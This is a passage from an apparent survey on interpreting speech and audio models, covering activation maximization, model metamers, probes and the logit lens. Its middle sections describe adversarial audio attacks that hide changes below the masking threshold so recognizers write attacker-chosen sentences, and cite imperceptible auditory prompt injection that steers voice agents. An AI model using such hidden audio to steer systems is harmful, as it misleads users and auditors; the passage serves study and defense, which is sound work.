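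$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}-\epsilon_2\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The term with ε₁ raises the activation, and the term with ε₂ makes the input more natural. Instead of calculating a penalty, one can correct the input directly at every step, for example by blurring it slightly.

An input that activates one unit may activate others just as much. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two similar antelopes whose output units tend to respond to the same synthesized picture. A speech classifier could have this problem with "tree" and "three". Suppose one sound gives both words an activation of 10, and another gives "three" 8 and "tree" 2. Maximizing the activation for "three" selects the first sound, although it doesn't distinguish the words. Maximizing the probability of "three" selects the second. If these are the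 only two words, that probability is 0.998 for the second sound and 0.5 for the first.

The main argument for synthesis, made in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is that it can separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized pictures that made an image-captioning network produce a caption about a bird on a branch, and the pictures showed branches without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network still mentioned it. Real photographs alone would have been unlikely to suggest this, because most of them show the bird and the branch together.

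### Image regularizers on a spectrogram

Many of the regularizers for images rely on properties that a spectrogram lacks. One regularizer, jitter, shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction before each optimization step, so that only patterns that work in many positions survive. Sideways shifts are harmless in a spectrogram because they only move the sound in time, but vertical shifts change the sound itself and pull the harmonics of a voice out of tune with each other, even on the mel scale. Some changes of frequency matter less. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* points out that a musical note keeps its identity when it moves by an octave. Vertical jitter would also work against any pattern that activates the unit only at one frequency, such as the formant of a vowel.

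Rotation makes even less sense, because it mixes time with frequency. Suppose a spectrogram has 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz and a column every 10 milliseconds. Rotating one second of it by 5 degrees can turn a steady tone into a glide from 200 Hz to about 490 Hz. The same rotation spreads a click, which has energy at all frequencies, over 70 milliseconds.

Blurring and the total variation penalty both favor smooth images. The penalty adds up the squared differences between neighboring cells, so four rows with levels of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a penalty of 3, while four rows at 0.5 have a penalty of 0. The first pattern resembles the harmonics of a voice and the second resembles noise. Smoothing therefore tends to fill the gaps between harmonics, which makes a voice sound more like a whisper. It also weakens sudden onsets such as the burst of a /t/. If the spectrogram is normalized so that zero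 means average energy, silence is an extreme value, so a penalty on extreme values discourages pauses.

Small shifts in time and a little added noise carry over to sound as regularizers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) write in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that it is not obvious what else to use in audio.

### Early results in audio

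Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, tried activation maximization on a classifier that recognized 35 spoken commands, such as "left" and "off", with 83% accuracy. They either changed the mel-spectrogram directly or changed a short code that a decoder, trained on recordings of the same commands, turned into a mel-spectrogram. They started from 10,000 random inputs per word and gave the results to a second classifier of the same design. They also used a vocoder to turn some of the results into sound, which listeners rated from 1 (completely unclear) to 5 (excellent).

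| | Direct optimization | Through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier recognized the intended word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier recognized it too | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with an average rating above 1.5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |

Direct optimization scattered isolated dots over the spectrogram, which the classifier recognized but few others did. The decoder produced horizontal bands resembling formants. Most of these sounds were still poor. On the rating scale, 2 meant poor but audible speech, and a real recording passed through the vocoder scored about 4. The second classifier's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a decoder that has learned only 35 commands will tend to produce something like one of them, and any classifier trained on those commands may recognize it.

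When Soomro and colleagues started from real recordings instead of noise, direct optimization was rated higher than optimization through the decoder (3.58 against 2.97), because passing a recording through the decoder smoothed it and added artifacts.

Parekh and colleagues compared their own method with an earlier one, FLINT, on a classifier of everyday sounds. They took recordings with added white noise, weakened them, and ran 1,500 steps of activation maximization for the internal attributes that FLINT had identified as relevant. This added definite patterns to the spectrograms of a rooster and a sheep, but Parekh and colleagues found the patterns very hard to interpret by eye. Listening didn't help, because the noise usually remained and the patterns didn't correspond to any recognizable sound. They judged this from a few examples and were proposing a competing method, but their finding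 agrees with the low ratings for direct optimization.

*Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) avoided the vocoder by optimizing a waveform for the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0. The method adjusts the strengths of the frequency components, with high frequencies scaled down, and converts them to a waveform. Before each step, it shifts the waveform slightly in time and adds noise. The results sounded "faintly speech-like" when units in the early transformer layers were activated at a single moment and silence was encouraged elsewhere. Keeping a unit active throughout produced chaotic sounds with some repeating features. Only the experimenter judged these sounds, and scaling down the high frequencies makes even noise sound a little more like speech. The experiments show that the method can run on a speech encoder, but they don't establish what any unit detects.

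### What a generator adds

The decoder of Soomro and colleagues is a simple case of a generator, a network *G* that turns a code *h* into a natural-looking input. Activation maximization then changes the code:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a\big(G(h_t)\big)}{\partial h_t}$$

The search can now produce only sounds the generator can make, which are easier to recognize. But if the unit responds to a hiss at 3,000 Hz and the generator has learned only speech, the search may produce an "s", and a listener would conclude that the unit detects "s". Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful generator raises the risk of such misleading results.

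They also trained an image classifier on photographs with swapped color channels, then synthesized pictures for it using a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The pictures had the swapped colors, so the generator could represent something it had not seen in training, which is some reason for optimism. An equivalent test in audio would be to train a recognizer on speech with a constant hum and check whether a generator trained on clean speech reproduces the hum.

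*How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (Glytsos and McFee, 2026) gives an idea of how much a generator can fill in when it reconstructs music. Glytsos and McFee adapted a pretrained audio generator to rebuild five-second excerpts from embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces from a recording. They checked how often a reconstruction was closer to its own source than to any other excerpt in a test set of 26,367. This was true of 0.4% of reconstructions from the sound classifier VGGish and 89.4% of those from EnCodec, an encoder trained to preserve the signal. The gap was much smaller when measured with a music tagger, whose ten most likely tags for source and reconstruction overlapped by 73% for VGGish and 85% for EnCodec. The VGGish reconstructions often had a similar texture and mixture of instruments but the wrong pitch or timing, so the generator had evidently supplied much of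 the detail. A listener without the original could not tell which details came from the embedding.

A detail missing from a reconstruction is just as hard to interpret. *What does a network layer hear?* (2019) reconstructed speech from successive layers of a speech recognizer and found that the speaker's characteristics and background noise gradually disappeared. The recognizer may discard them, but Glytsos and McFee caution that a failed reconstruction may also reflect the limits of the decoder. So an auditor who hears a neutral voice in a reconstruction from a voice agent's late layers can't conclude that the caller's accent has no influence there.

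### Collecting real clips

The alternative is to play many recordings to the model and pick those that activate a unit most. These clips need no regularizer or vocoder, and they are certain to be natural. Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, did this for the smallest version of Whisper, using 10,000 two-second clips. To make the relevant sound stand out, Reid amplified the audio around the point where the unit was most active.

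Reid gave speech-sound labels to 37 of the first 50 units in one layer of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the audio. These labels ranged from narrow ones like "m" and "p" to broad ones like "vowels". Two other units responded to noise and one to the sound of a microphone turning on. The remaining ten had no label. Reid also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features, and found features corresponding to phonemes.

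Amplifying one moment assumes that a unit responds to sound near its own position in the recording. Reid's other experiments partly support this. Replacing the first second of the encoder's output with its output for silence removed the first two words of a transcript and left the rest intact. The model also transcribed fairly accurately when each position had access only to the 1.5 seconds on either side, although it lost the opening words. With only 0.4 seconds on either side, the transcript shrank to three words. A unit may therefore depend on sounds well outside the amplified moment.

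The clips that activate a unit most strongly can be related by meaning rather than sound. In the first layer of Whisper's decoder, which writes the text, Reid found a unit whose top clips included "cheese", "I'm a steak" and "after dinner". The transcripts all relate to food, which someone comparing only the sounds would miss.

Counting can reveal patterns that a listener might overlook in single clips. In the convolutional speech recognizer Jasper, the strongest half-second clips for many early-layer features come almost entirely from speakers of one gender. This is less common in deeper layers. An early-layer feature labeled "o" may therefore respond to a low voice as well as to the vowel.

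### What the top clips leave out

The clips that activate a unit most strongly cover only the upper end of its range. When Reid also listened to clips at lower levels of activation, a unit that had seemed to respond to a single sound turned out to respond to "sh", "ch" and "j", and another to "c" and "g". People make the sounds in each group in similar ways, so each unit may still detect one broad acoustic property. But Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) report in *AR&D* that single units in audio-language models frequently respond to several unrelated concepts.

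Some automated methods leave out part of a unit's activation range by design. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) compares clips that reach at least 60% of a unit's highest activation with clips that reach at most 20%. If the highest activation is 10, clips between 2 and 6 are left out of the explanation. Because the cutoffs depend on the single highest-scoring clip, one unusual recording with an activation of 20 would raise the upper cutoff from 6 to 12 and exclude every clip that previously counted as strong.

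A label can fit a unit's top clips but do little to distinguish that unit from others. *AND* (2024) uses automatic descriptions of the top clips to explain units in an audio classifier. Clips for units described as "loud" did have a larger average amplitude, which confirms that the word suits the clips. But "loud" appeared in the descriptions of 22,612 of 55,346 units, about 41%, so the word hardly distinguishes one unit from another. A more demanding test is whether the label predicts the unit's activation on new recordings. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) applies this test to features of a voice-cloning system. It also checks whether the activating clips belong together and whether the label stays the same when the labeling is repeated with different clips.

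Reid acknowledges that relying on clips from a dataset may bias the features toward that dataset. For example, if a unit responds to a 100 Hz hum and the dataset contains only studio speech, the top clips might all be deep voices. If the dataset includes phone calls, the clips will have both voices and hums, and a listener is likely to name the voice as the feature. An auditor can determine which one the unit responds to by filtering the hum out of the clips and measuring the unit's activation again.

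Top clips also don't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) examined this separately for a general-purpose audio model. They identified class-specific units and confirmed that these units affected classification. However, the units also responded across different categories of sound with similar acoustic properties, such as musical pitch.

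### Model metamers

Activation maximization looks for the sound that activates a unit most. Feather and colleagues asked which other sounds produce the same activations as a given recording. They called these sounds model metamers, after metamers in color vision, which are physically different lights that look identical to people. If a network ignores the same differences between sounds as human hearing does, people should still recognize a spoken word from its metamer.

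To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations *A* that a two-second speech clip produced at one stage of a network. They then started from faint white noise and changed its waveform to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where *A′* stands for the activations of the changing sound. They ran 24,000 steps for each metamer and halved the maximum step size every 3,000. Each stage computes its activations from the stage before, so a close match at one stage also produces a close match at all later ones. Earlier stages remain free to differ. Feather and colleagues used no regularizer in the main experiments, because making the sounds more natural would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

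A metamer had to meet two criteria before people heard it. The first was that its activations had to match those of the original better than could happen by chance. Feather and colleagues compared the match with a distribution from a million random pairs of training examples, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum x^2}{\sum (x-y)^2}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the activations for the original and the metamer. If the squared differences add up to 1% of the squared activations, the ratio is 20 dB. Under the second criterion, the network had to assign the same word to both sounds.

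The study tested two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a clip. Both first used a fixed model of the inner ear to turn the clip into a cochleagram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency. One then processed it with a nine-stage convolutional network, and the other with ResNet50, a much deeper design from computer vision. Twenty listeners, recruited online and screened for headphones, heard natural clips and metamers from different stages. They typed their answers from a list of 793 words, so a random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. People get about 86% right on natural speech in this task.

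People easily recognized metamers from early stages of both networks, but their recognition dropped sharply at late stages. The late-stage metamers sounded like noise, although the networks still recognized them as accurately as the original words. Poor optimization doesn't explain why people failed to recognize them, because the activations matched closely and small differences in how closely they matched did not predict how well people did.

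An older experiment produced more recognizable results. *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017) rebuilt waveforms from a speech recognizer's activations, and the speaker's gender remained audible up to the late convolutional layers. For the fully connected layers that follow, the method needed an extra penalty to keep the sound's total energy close to the original. The networks and procedures differed, so the depth at which a sound becomes unrecognizable probably varies between recognizers.

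### Changes that make metamers easier to recognize

Feather and colleagues then used adversarial training, retraining both networks on sounds with small changes chosen to mislead them. Training with changes to the waveform made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognize in four of five comparisons. Training with changes to the cochleagram helped more, and did so in every comparison. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Even after the best training, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognizable.

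The evidence that architecture matters comes from their experiments with images. Many networks skip positions as they shrink an image, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. Filtering out the fine detail before shrinking the image made metamers from the middle stages much easier to recognize, but those from the final stages improved little. A smoothness regularizer also helped somewhat, though less than adversarial training. Networks trained without labels had the same problem as those trained with them.

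Auditory networks that better predicted activity in listeners' auditory cortex did not have metamers that were more recognizable to people (a correlation of −0.06). People were more likely to recognize a network's metamers if other networks recognized them too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that it ignores differences that matter both to people and to other networks. They consider whether individual people also have such quirks, which nobody can currently test. Their main argument against this possibility is that changes in training considerably reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them.

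The most relevant follow-up on metamers, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), studied images. It confirmed that late-stage metamers of a single network are unrecognizable, and found that matching several networks at once can produce recognizable pictures. The same approach might work for speech recognizers, but the resulting sounds would reflect what the recognizers have in common, and an auditor usually wants to know about one of them. Using a generator to improve the sound has a similar drawback.

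*From sound to source* compared people and networks on environmental sounds, including distorted recordings and scenes with several sources. Networks trained on large datasets came closest to human performance, although all of them fell short in some respects. This doesn't contradict the metamer results, because a network can classify natural sounds as people do and still classify some noise as a word.

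### Reading a late-stage unit by ear

The metamer results limit what a label for a late-stage unit can mean. Suppose all the top clips for such a unit contain the word "water". The unit's activation depends only on the activations *A* of the stage before it, so *a*(*x*) = *g*(*A*(*x*)) for some function *g*. If a noise-like sound *x′* has the same activations at that stage as a clip *x*, then

$$a(x')=g\big(A(x')\big)=g\big(A(x)\big)=a(x)$$

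The unit responds to the noise as strongly as to the word. "Water" describes the natural recordings that activate it, but not the other sounds that do. Top clips can't reveal those sounds, because they are unlikely to be in any collection of recordings. A generator trained on speech will probably miss them too. Direct optimization may find them, but the listener will hear only noise.

This doesn't mean that the network relies on something strange when it processes ordinary speech. The original recording and its metamer produce the same activations, and the search may have ended in noise because it started from noise. Feather and colleagues also note that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly. The two networks they tested had learned only to recognize words in short clips, so the results may differ for Whisper or a speech-to-speech model trained on many tasks.

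Naming a unit by ear is safer at early stages, where metamers still sound like the original. At late stages, an auditor can treat the name as a prediction and test it on ordinary calls, with callers and phone lines that were not in the original clips. If a unit seems to respond to an accent, for example, its activation should change when the same speaker says the same sentence in a different accent, and stay about the same when only the background noise changes.

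## What inaudible changes to a recording reveal

Model metamers are sounds that a network treats as the same although people hear them as different. Adversarial examples show the opposite mismatch, because they are inputs altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers have mostly studied them as a security problem, but they also matter for explanations. If a model reacts to a change nobody can hear, a reviewer can't find the cause of its output by listening.

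### Attacks on speech recognizers and their listening tests

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small change to a recording can make a speech recognizer write almost any sentence. They took 100 recordings, chose 10 wrong transcripts for each, and obtained every one of them from DeepSpeech, a neural recognizer to which they had full access. They could also make the recognizer transcribe classical music as speech, or speech as silence. They measured the change δ by comparing its largest sample with the largest sample of the recording *x*:

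$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

The changes averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so the largest sample of the change was about 3% of the largest sample of the recording. Carlini and Wagner described the changes as nearly inaudible and invited readers to listen, but did not run a listening test.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing model behind mp3 compression to keep the changes close to or below the masking threshold, the level below which the rest of the recording hides them. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and tested the altered recordings on people. When 22 listeners typed what they heard, their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody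 understood the hidden sentence. When listeners compared versions of the same recording side by side, they usually rated the quality of the original higher. The changes therefore didn't affect which words people understood, but people could often hear them when they had the original for comparison.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues also used the masking threshold, and their attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings they tried with Lingvo, a more modern recognizer. They recruited 80 people online, gave each person one of three listening tasks, and included examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

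| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered recording | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners who judged one recording at a time heard noise in Qin and colleagues' examples about as often as in clean speech. Some of the changes became audible when listeners could compare an example directly with the original, so "inaudible" is a fair description only when they can't make that comparison.

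### Why a small change can be easy to hear

Carlini and Wagner's measure, a type called a distance norm, comes from research on images, where a small enough limit on the change to any pixel usually makes the change invisible. It works poorly for sound because it leaves out what else is playing. As Qin and colleagues point out, limiting the largest change to any sample tends to spread a faint change evenly over the whole recording, including the pauses. If someone speaks at 70 dB in a room with a background level of 30 dB, a steady hiss 31 dB below the speech has a level of 39 dB. The speech probably hides the hiss, but in the pauses it is 9 dB louder than the background and easy to hear.

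The total energy of an added sound doesn't match how audible it is either, because noise hides a tone much better than a tone hides noise. Schönherr and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When they kept the changes strictly to the masking threshold, the recording was on average 19.4 dB stronger than the added sound. When they let the changes exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB, there was less added sound, and the recording was 21.8 dB stronger. Listeners still gave the strict version a slightly higher average rating, though this difference was not statistically significant.

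### What a reviewer would miss

Suppose a change δ lies below the masking threshold of a recording *x*, and a recognizer transcribes *x* correctly but *x* + δ incorrectly. The two recordings sound the same, so the wrong transcript must depend on the inaudible change, at least in combination with the audible speech.

Playing back an excerpt may not reveal how the recording was changed. Surrounding speech hides the change, and without that speech the change may be audible but is unlikely to mean anything to the listener. When Schönherr and colleagues played people only the difference between altered and original recordings, nobody recognized any speech in it.

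Even a faithful saliency map can be just as unhelpful. The change barely affects the brightness of a spectrogram cell that also contains speech. If the map correctly highlights such a cell in a vowel, a reviewer will probably conclude that the recognizer misidentified the vowel, even though the same vowel was in the original recording, which the recognizer transcribed correctly.

### Are such recordings too rare to matter?

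The evidence suggests that adversarial examples hardly ever occur by accident. Adding random noise too faint to affect ordinary transcripts stopped Carlini and Wagner's examples from working. Qin and colleagues' inaudible examples never worked in simulated rooms with echoes. They also made a version that worked in such rooms about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean speech. A chance adversarial example is therefore a very unlikely explanation when two callers get different answers from a voice agent. Deliberate attacks are a more realistic concern, since Chen, Wang and colleagues found that sounds users are unlikely to notice can steer commercial voice agents (*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, 2026).

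The reply also leaves open whether models use inaudible sound in ordinary recordings. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) provide direct evidence in *Dompteur*, where they removed everything below the masking threshold from 333 ordinary recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, although the filter was designed to remove only what people can't hear. They conclude that Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible information.

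Like other removal tests, however, this one leaves gaps in the recordings unlike anything in Kaldi's training data. When the researchers trained the recognizer on filtered speech, its error rate on filtered speech was 6.50%, only 0.6 points above the original figure. The inaudible parts therefore contain little that a recognizer needs. The original recognizer may have learned to depend on them anyway, or the gaps may have caused the extra errors. Filling the gaps with new noise, also below the masking threshold, could separate these explanations. If the error rate returned to about 5.9%, the gaps were probably the cause.

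Under either explanation, processing designed to be inaudible changed the recognizer's transcript, and nobody had searched for a change that would mislead it. Audio compression also makes changes that people aren't supposed to hear, so two recordings that sound the same to an auditor could lead to different transcripts without any attack. This experiment does not show how often that happens with real compression formats.

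### Using altered recordings to test explanations

Adversarial examples can also be used to test explanations. If a model gives the right output for the original recording and a wrong one for the altered version, the alteration caused the error, and an explanation of the wrong output should help a reviewer find it. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of music.

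They tested LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior near that input. They divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles, replaced random combinations of them with the average level, and ran the network on 8,192 such versions. LIME then fits the formula

$$g(z)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{20}w_j z_j$$

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if rectangle *j* is present and 0 if it is blanked, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub> is the rectangle's importance. A fidelity score indicates how closely the formula reproduces the network's outputs.

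The researchers first drew shapes on spectrograms until the network misclassified the music as singing. LIME seemed to work well here, highlighting the shapes with fairly high fidelity scores. They then made much subtler changes, either to the waveform or directly to the spectrogram, and used LIME to find the three most important rectangles. To check the result, they added to the original excerpt only the parts of the change that fell in those rectangles. If LIME had found the cause, this should have reversed the network's decision.

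| Change in the network's decision | Reversed, waveform altered | Reversed, spectrogram altered |
|---|---|---|
| From "no singing" to "singing" | 53% | 41% |
| From "singing" to "no singing" | 21% | 32% |

Choosing the rectangles where the change was largest worked better for almost any number of rectangles. An auditor could not use this method, because it requires the original recording, but the result shows that better choices existed.

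In a stricter test, Praher and colleagues selected excerpts where altering a single rectangle reversed the decision. LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of them, which is far better than guessing, which would succeed once in 20 times, but would mislead a reviewer more often than not. The fidelity score did little to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones, because its values for the two overlapped strongly.

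The test may be somewhat unfair to LIME, which measures the effect of blanking a rectangle, whereas the researchers measured the effect of adding the alteration to the original. Suppose the network now detects singing because of a guitar note in one rectangle together with the alteration in another. Blanking the guitar note could also reverse the decision, so a high LIME ranking for it would be justified. But an auditor asking why two similar calls had different results needs to find the difference between them, which LIME often missed.

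Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, extended the comparison to five image classifiers and 13 explanation methods. An earlier image study, *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019), had found LIME better than two gradient methods at locating altered regions. Hoedt and colleagues also found that LIME was the best method when its segments followed the outlines in the picture. Its top three segments then reversed 38% to 69% of decisions, depending on the classifier, compared with 14% to 41% when the segments were a grid of squares. Part of this gap arises because the outlined segments were larger, so three of them covered more of the picture. However, LIME also did better with outlined segments when both kinds covered a similar share.

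For images, LIME did at least as well as choosing the segments with the largest changes, while for singing it did worse. The comparison included only one audio model and one explanation method for it, and the researchers altered the images and recordings differently, so the result may not mean that explanations are harder for sound. The audio test also used rectangular segments, which were a poor choice for LIME even on images. Segments that follow harmonics or separate sources might have given better results.

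All these tests examine how well an explanation identifies a change that affected the output. An explanation can also change when the output does not. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that altering a recording can substantially shift a deepfake detector's saliency map while the prediction stays the same and software still rates the sound quality as high.

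### Recognizers that ignore what people can't hear

If inaudible sound is the problem, one solution is to keep it away from the model. This is the purpose of Dompteur, the system that Eisenhofer and colleagues built from Kaldi. It compares the level *S* of each spectrogram cell with the masking threshold *H* and applies a time-frequency mask:

$$M(t,f)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(t,f)\le H(t,f)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

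The margin Φ makes the filter stricter than human hearing. Dompteur also discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers trained the recognizer on filtered speech, then attacked it with full knowledge of the defense, using 50 recordings.

| Recognizer | Successful attacks | Average level of the speech relative to the added sound |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, change hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
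| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | no successes |

Without a margin, the filter did not prevent attacks, but they needed more added sound. With a 12 dB margin, the added sound in the two successful attacks was much stronger than the speech. In a listening test with 355 people, attacks on Dompteur were significantly easier to hear than attacks on unmodified Kaldi. The strictest filter also raised the word error rate on ordinary speech to 7.83%, from 5.90% for unmodified Kaldi.

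Dompteur filters out inaudible sound before it reaches the recognizer. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave it unfiltered speech, its word error rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33%, so it had largely learned to ignore the inaudible parts. They didn't test explanations, but with the filter on, a saliency map of Dompteur should highlight only cells with sound that an average listener could hear. A reviewer would then have one less reason to reject a correct map.

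The filter does less to help a reviewer interpret the highlighted cells. It keeps or removes whole cells, so a faint change in a cell with loud speech passes through with the speech, and one score per cell still can't separate the two. Even audible changes may be meaningless to a listener. The successful attacks on Dompteur sounded like noisy recordings, not like the sentence the recognizer wrote. Eisenhofer and colleagues hope that future systems will be misled only by changes so large that a person would hear the false sentence too. For such a system, playing back the relevant sound would be much more informative.

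An auditor can't retrain someone else's voice agent, but can apply a similar filter to recorded calls and submit the original and filtered versions several times each, because the wording of the answers can vary by chance. If the answers stay the same, inaudible sound probably did not determine them. If they change, the auditor can fill the gaps left by the filter with other inaudible noise and test again before concluding that the agent used inaudible sound in the original call.

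## Measuring and changing the internal states of speech models

The methods covered so far score or change the sound and observe how the model reacts. Even when they work perfectly, they can't answer some of an auditor's questions. For example, a correct saliency map over a formant can't show whether the formant mattered because of the vowel or because of the speaker's identity, even though the network may represent the two separately.

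Since 2025, researchers have increasingly studied activations directly, as Reid had done for Whisper in 2023. One reason is that most audio-language models pass encoded audio to a text language model, and tools for looking inside text models already existed. Some of these tools only read the activations, which can show that information is present. Others change the activations and let the rest of the network run, which can show that the change affects the output.

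In such a language model, audio and text occupy a sequence of positions, each with its own vector. Every layer adds to these vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and the vector at the last position determines the next word.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the recording from a network's activations. For a linear probe, with *h* for the activations at one layer, the prediction is

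$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights *W* and bias *b*, and the speech model stays fixed. If the probe does well on new recordings, the property is present at that layer in a form that weighted sums can extract.

In *Beyond Transcription*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues probed the encoder of a large version of Whisper. Their probes identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and distinguished four accents of English with 97.0% accuracy. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with the same encoder, was right only 87.8% of the time when asked for the speaker's gender. The researchers conclude that the model contains more information than its answers express. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the gender probe was trained on 2,000 labeled examples and Qwen2-Audio was given only a question.

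Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 non-speech recordings, mostly ones for which Whisper produced coherent words, and 400 recordings of speech. A probe on the decoder's activations at the end of the transcript perfectly separated the two sets at layers 10 to 28. The activations may therefore have contained the information that nobody was speaking, even though Whisper produced words. But the decoder's activations also reflect the text it has just written. If invented transcripts tend to contain stock phrases, the probe could have detected those instead.

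Probes need controls, because even an untrained network passes on some properties of the sound. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) also ran every probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights. A probe for telling spoken questions from statements scored 0.81 on one model's encoder and 0.55 on its random copy, so only the difference reflects what the encoder had learned. They also put all of each speaker's recordings in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise an accent probe could succeed by recognizing individual voices.

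High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the probed property. For example, a probe could identify callers' accents with 97% accuracy from the internal states of an agent that treats all callers alike.

### Reading activations as words

The logit lens needs no training. A language model normally ends by comparing the last layer's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The lens applies this final step to an earlier layer ℓ:

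$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{(\ell)})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

*W*<sub>U</sub> is the table of token vectors, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranking of all tokens for any layer and position, including positions that hold audio.

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to Qwen3-Omni, whose language model has 48 layers. They kept a written question and its four options fixed, changed only the sound, and checked which option the lens ranked highest at any audio position within a band of layers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

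| Layers | Right recording | Another recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

In the middle layers, accuracy was clearly higher with the right recording than with silence, because accuracy with silence fell while accuracy with the right recording hardly changed from the early layers. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the middle layers as where the sound's effect is easiest to separate from the model's prior biases, not where it is strongest.

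Their main example pairs an audio clip with the question of which president was forced to resign. Qwen3-Omni's transcript of the clip is garbled, but at the audio positions the lens ranked "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" first at various layers. The researchers interpret this as a hidden chain of inference. However, the audio positions come before the question, and in this kind of network a position receives no information from later ones. The words therefore can't be steps towards answering the question, although the model may later use them to answer it.

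Fan and colleagues list several other caveats. The failed transcript doesn't prove that nobody in the clip spoke those words. The logit lens takes less computation than the more faithful method it replaces, the examples are hand-picked, and the main test set has only 140 clips, most of them without speech. A relevant word appeared at only 4% to 30% of the audio positions, so a randomly chosen position often looks like noise. Searching the readout only for English words could also miss relevant ones, because 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were Chinese, even though the clips and questions were in English.

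Glazer and colleagues built a similar lens for Whisper by passing an earlier encoder layer's output to the decoder. From layer 26 of 32, the decoder transcribed a passage that begins "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, probably because the model had memorized it from a collection of emotional speech. These words most likely come from the decoder, which completes unfamiliar input with fluent text. Any lens that relies on a model's own output stage can add words in this way.

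### Sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, single units respond to several unrelated things because a layer represents more properties than it has units and stores each property as a combination of units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate properties. It rewrites the activations *x* as a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

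$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

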